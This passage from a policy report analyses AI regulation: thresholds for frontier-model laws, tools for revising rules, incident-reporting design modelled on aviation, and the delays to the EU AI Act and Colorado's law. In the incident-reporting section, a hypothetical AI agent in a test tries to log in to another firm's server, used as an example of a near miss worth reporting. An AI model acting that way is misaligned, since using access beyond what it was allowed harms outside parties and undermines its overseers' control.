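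Kaplan and his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

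Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when training methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers. The proposal is also voluntary, and a regulator would need access to confidential measurements to check it.

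Revenue, which SB 53 already uses alongside compute, is far easier to check, but it is a weak indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Spending would be a better measure for such a company. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that does not use compute and covers anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The bill would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, but a more efficient developer could still spend too little to be covered.

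The number of users is a good measure of risk for harms that grow with exposure, such as bad advice to teenagers. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold like this would have missed one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because it had no public users.

CSIS finds that countries and American states disagree about key definitions and scope, and that such details have held up legislation before. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list which companies to cover among California's main choices in carrying out SB 53. The minimum standards that California proposed in November would apply to every AI company, so they would need no compute threshold. But their content would matter much more, because a standard that is reasonable for OpenAI could be very expensive for a company of five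 people.

Combining measures seems better than relying on one, but it matters how a law combines them. Most of SB 53's duties apply only when a model took high compute *and* its developer has high revenue. The AI Act requires high compute *or* a decision by the Commission. California could likewise make one condition enough, by covering every model from a company above the revenue threshold regardless of compute. That would cover all the Claude models, but also a small model that a large bank had trained to sort its mail. The bank would then have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes unless legislators wrote another definition to exclude it.

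## Ways to keep a rule current after it is passed

California's compute threshold and New York City's definition of a hiring tool would do less damage if someone could correct them quickly. Scholars of financial and environmental law have long debated how to correct laws passed in a crisis, and whether they should expire unless the legislature renews them. An expiry date can remove a bad rule, but it also gives companies a second chance to defeat a good rule when it comes up for renewal.

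### The dispute over laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues for expiry dates in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). One of her main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Senate approved it by 99 votes to 0. Romano had earlier compared its corporate governance provisions with the available research and found little evidence that they would work. In her account, legislators in a crisis must act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that already exist. The law is then hard to change, because repealing it takes as many votes as passing it. She proposes that Congress review such laws after about five years, and that they lapse unless it votes to keep them.

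Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a vivid danger makes people neglect how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, people typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein and Timur Kuran had described something similar at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump. News coverage made the danger easy to imagine, public alarm produced more coverage, and Congress passed an expensive clean-up law in 1980. Sunstein proposes that experts compare costs and benefits before the government acts.

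In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee of Columbia University replied to Romano that investors rarely organise, because they are numerous and each has little at stake, while banks lobby all the time. Only a crash makes the public angry enough to overcome that advantage. Once the anger fades, the industry gets the law delayed or weakened. In 2010, for example, Congress exempted small companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's outside audit of internal controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. An expiry date would make the industry's task easier, since opponents would only have to block the renewal.

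Coffee's argument applies fairly well to AI, because AI companies have permanent lobbyists and most people harmed by a risk score or a deepfake don't know one another. Romano's worry about laws that nobody can change fits Congress better than the states, which have passed most American AI laws and can amend them every year. Her case for review is stronger for AI than for accounting, but her interval looks too long, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

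Sunstein's argument is harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists could at least try to estimate how much of a chemical people near Love Canal had absorbed. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a chatbot makes a suicide more likely, or how often it talks someone out of one, and a few dozen lawsuits are not enough to produce one. Legislators may be overreacting, but anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis would have to guess at the same numbers. The problem was smaller with Grok because researchers could count the images.

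Environmental law also shows why expiry dates can be risky. If a limit on a toxic chemical lapses for two years, whatever is released in that time stays in the ground after the limit returns. If the European ban on nudification systems lapsed, nobody could recall the open models that developers released in the meantime. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force seems better for harms like these. Expiry makes more sense for an expensive duty that legislators are trying out.

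### Five tools for updating a rule

| Tool | Example | Who decides | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty with guidance | "Adequate" safeguards against fake nudes | Regulator, then the courts | Months | Companies can't be sure what complies |
| Power to amend lists and thresholds | AI Act's high-risk list and compute threshold | Commission, subject to a veto | Three to six months after adoption | Officials decide who has duties |
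| Technical standards | Standards for high-risk systems | Standards committees | Years | Outsiders have little influence |
| Review or expiry clause | Yearly review of the AI Act's bans | Legislature | A year or more | Every review invites lobbying |
| Permit conditions | California's freeway restriction on Waymo | One agency | Days | The rule binds one company |

A regulator can issue guidance without a vote in parliament. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how makers of regulated products can fit the AI Act's duties into their existing safety procedures. By 2 September it must publish guidance on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after release, including a voluntary template. The original Act provided for a binding template, but the European Union dropped it in the Digital Omnibus to give developers more flexibility. A company that uses the voluntary template will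 have a good argument that it complied, but no guarantee. Courts can also reject a regulator's interpretation of a rule, as they now can with the FCC's ruling on cloned voices.

Amending lists and thresholds gives companies more certainty because the result is binding. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or add uses to the high-risk list, through a "delegated act". The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the text. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, so an act could take effect three to six months after adoption. The Omnibus, an unusually fast law, took about eight months from proposal to signature, so a delegated act saves a modest amount of time by comparison.

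The Commission can use this power to add a high-risk use only in one of the eight areas already on the list, such as employment or education. It can't add to the bans at all, so the nudification ban needed a new law, even though the Act requires the Commission to review the bans every year. Parliament or the Council can also take the power away at any time. These limits partly address the complaint that unelected officials are making the law.

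California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the department proposed a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators agreed, the change would normally take effect a year later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had advised the state to make thresholds easy to update and to be ready to replace the metric behind them if it stopped working.

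Technical standards fill in details that legislators would struggle to write, such as how to test a system for bias. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an officially published standard has a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the AI standards by April 2025 when it made the request in May 2023, but they were still late when the Omnibus passed. Deciding how much bias to tolerate is partly political, yet anyone who wants to influence a standard has to send experts to meetings for years, which a large company can afford more easily than a group of benefit claimants.

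A review clause only requires someone to re-examine a rule, whereas an expiry clause sets what happens if nobody acts. The Commission's amending powers have elements of both. They run for five years from August 2024, then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Romano would presumably prefer them to lapse automatically. The Commission must report on how it has used them by 1 November 2028, less than a year after the first high-risk duties begin.

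Permit conditions are the fastest of the five tools, but most AI systems need no permit. For other systems, legislators could sensibly put the purpose in the statute, put numbers and lists in an annex that officials can amend subject to a veto, and leave test methods to standards. They should also specify in the statute what happens if the standards are late.

### Designing incident reports that improve the rules

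All of these tools depend on somebody noticing that a rule has stopped working. Aviation learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a clearance to approach the airport allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's pilots.

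The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and warns the industry. The aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes the penalty.

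*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* breaks such systems down into seven dimensions. ASRS and SB 53 differ on nearly all of them.

| Dimension | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Some learning, some accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation staff, to NASA | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
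| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly severe harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | The state knows who reported |
| What happens next | Analysis and warnings | Anonymised public summaries |

The first dimension affects the rest. People report more openly if nobody will punish them, but a regulator needs names and evidence to hold companies responsible. Few systems achieve both open reporting and accountability, so the paper suggests a separate system for each goal. For AI, that could mean a compulsory channel for serious incidents and a voluntary one for near misses.

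Compulsory reporting needs a clear definition of what to report, because companies exploit gaps. The paper cites research by Kesari on American data breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A definition that is too broad can overwhelm a small office with trivial reports.

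*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, then reviewing the reports often and widening the criteria where necessary. California started with a narrow definition but gave no agency the authority to widen it. The state's data breach law shows that the gradual approach can work, as the legislature has amended it several times to cover new kinds of information.

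Reports should come in two stages. Within days, the company can send a few lines so that officials can decide whether the danger is continuing. It can explain the causes later. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These deadlines probably have little effect yet, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the Commission's form includes an incident's "end date" but doesn't define it, so it could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day people stopped suffering harm.

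Near misses should count because there are many more of them than harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a reviewer who saw only the major harms would have missed most of the warnings. An AI company might find that an agent in a test had tried to log in to another firm's server and failed. SB 53 would probably not require the company to report this, but other laboratories would want to know before running a similar test.

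Relying on a voluntary channel alone would be risky. American railways copied ASRS, aviation's near-miss reporting system, with NASA also running their version, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also lack the strong unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A legislature could require companies to open the near-miss channel to their staff but let each employee decide what to report.

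Companies miss some incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users, doctors and the staff of other companies therefore also need a way to report. Aviation has several systems for this, including at least eight voluntary programmes that the US regulator runs for different groups of workers. Separate systems only help if someone combines their reports. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, which makes it hard to see patterns.

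Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents, but it can also hide evidence from victims. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the underlying logs, so that a family like the Raines could still use the conversations in court. It would also require the company to keep those logs, because companies that fear lawsuits may otherwise record less.

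Finally, someone has to analyse the reports and have a way to get the rule changed. For near misses, a body separate from the regulator is probably best, since a regulator may not welcome evidence that its own rules are failing. In transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't write rules. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. An AI law could likewise require the regulator to say publicly whether it will amend a definition, and why. A system like this costs more than a web form. The government's cybersecurity agency expected its compulsory reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although a system limited to frontier AI would be much smaller.

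### How revision delayed the EU's high-risk duties

The same powers that correct a rule can delay or weaken it, sometimes before it has applied to anyone.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
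| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Repealed; a narrower law starts 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, which also banned nudification systems, postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. Legislators said that standards and guidance were late, some countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance would have cost far more than expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. Legislators also had an economic aim, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

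Opponents, including the campaign network European Digital Rights, saw the wider simplification programme as a rollback of people's protections. The Omnibus also created a fairness problem. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that their slower competitors could put off.

The missing standards were a problem, especially for small developers who can't afford to work out compliance themselves. But the Commission had proposed a more careful solution. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The final law made those latest dates the only dates. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, but the duties can't start sooner if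 the standards are ready early.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties, which generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. For listed uses, this exemption can cover every system released during the extra 16 months. A developer can keep selling new copies as long as the design stays the same, which is a reason not to improve it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the Dutch government introduced a new risk model for benefits in 2027 and left it largely unchanged, the full duties might not apply until more than nine years after the childcare scandal brought down the cabinet.

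### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than respond to a single incident. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators first moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The original never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted.

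Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations between consumer advocates and critics who thought Colorado's 2024 law would cost too much. Technology companies warned that the law would drive businesses out of the state, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad support from both parties. EPIC, a privacy group, stressed that the replacement repealed significant parts of the original and delayed the rest.

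The biggest loss was the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law eliminated. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to disclosure, explanations and human review. For example, the old law would have required a landlord who uses software to score applicants to work to prevent discrimination before anyone complained. The new law instead requires the landlord to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider.

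These rights are useful and easier to understand than a general duty of care. But they depend on people using them, and few of the claimants the Dutch risk model selected objected. An applicant also can't see how the software scored everyone else, so a pattern of discrimination may go unnoticed.

Colorado's new AI law gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This provision expires on 1 January 2030, as 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news article. The expiry clause favours stricter enforcement, because companies that want to keep the grace period will have to persuade the legislature to extend it.

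Industry is again asking for more time. The law applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, and in October the attorney general was still drafting rules on what that means. He promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The complaint is fair, but writing the promise into the rules could resolve it, and Crenshaw offers this as a fallback. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

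Coffee's theory fits both revisions better than Romano's, since legislators changed these laws easily and mostly in industry's favour. But neither revision was the kind of review Romano meant. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's original law had never applied, so legislators had forecasts of compliance costs but no evidence from practice of what the rules would prevent. A review clause could avoid this by scheduling the review for a set number of years after the duties begin, rather than after the law passes.
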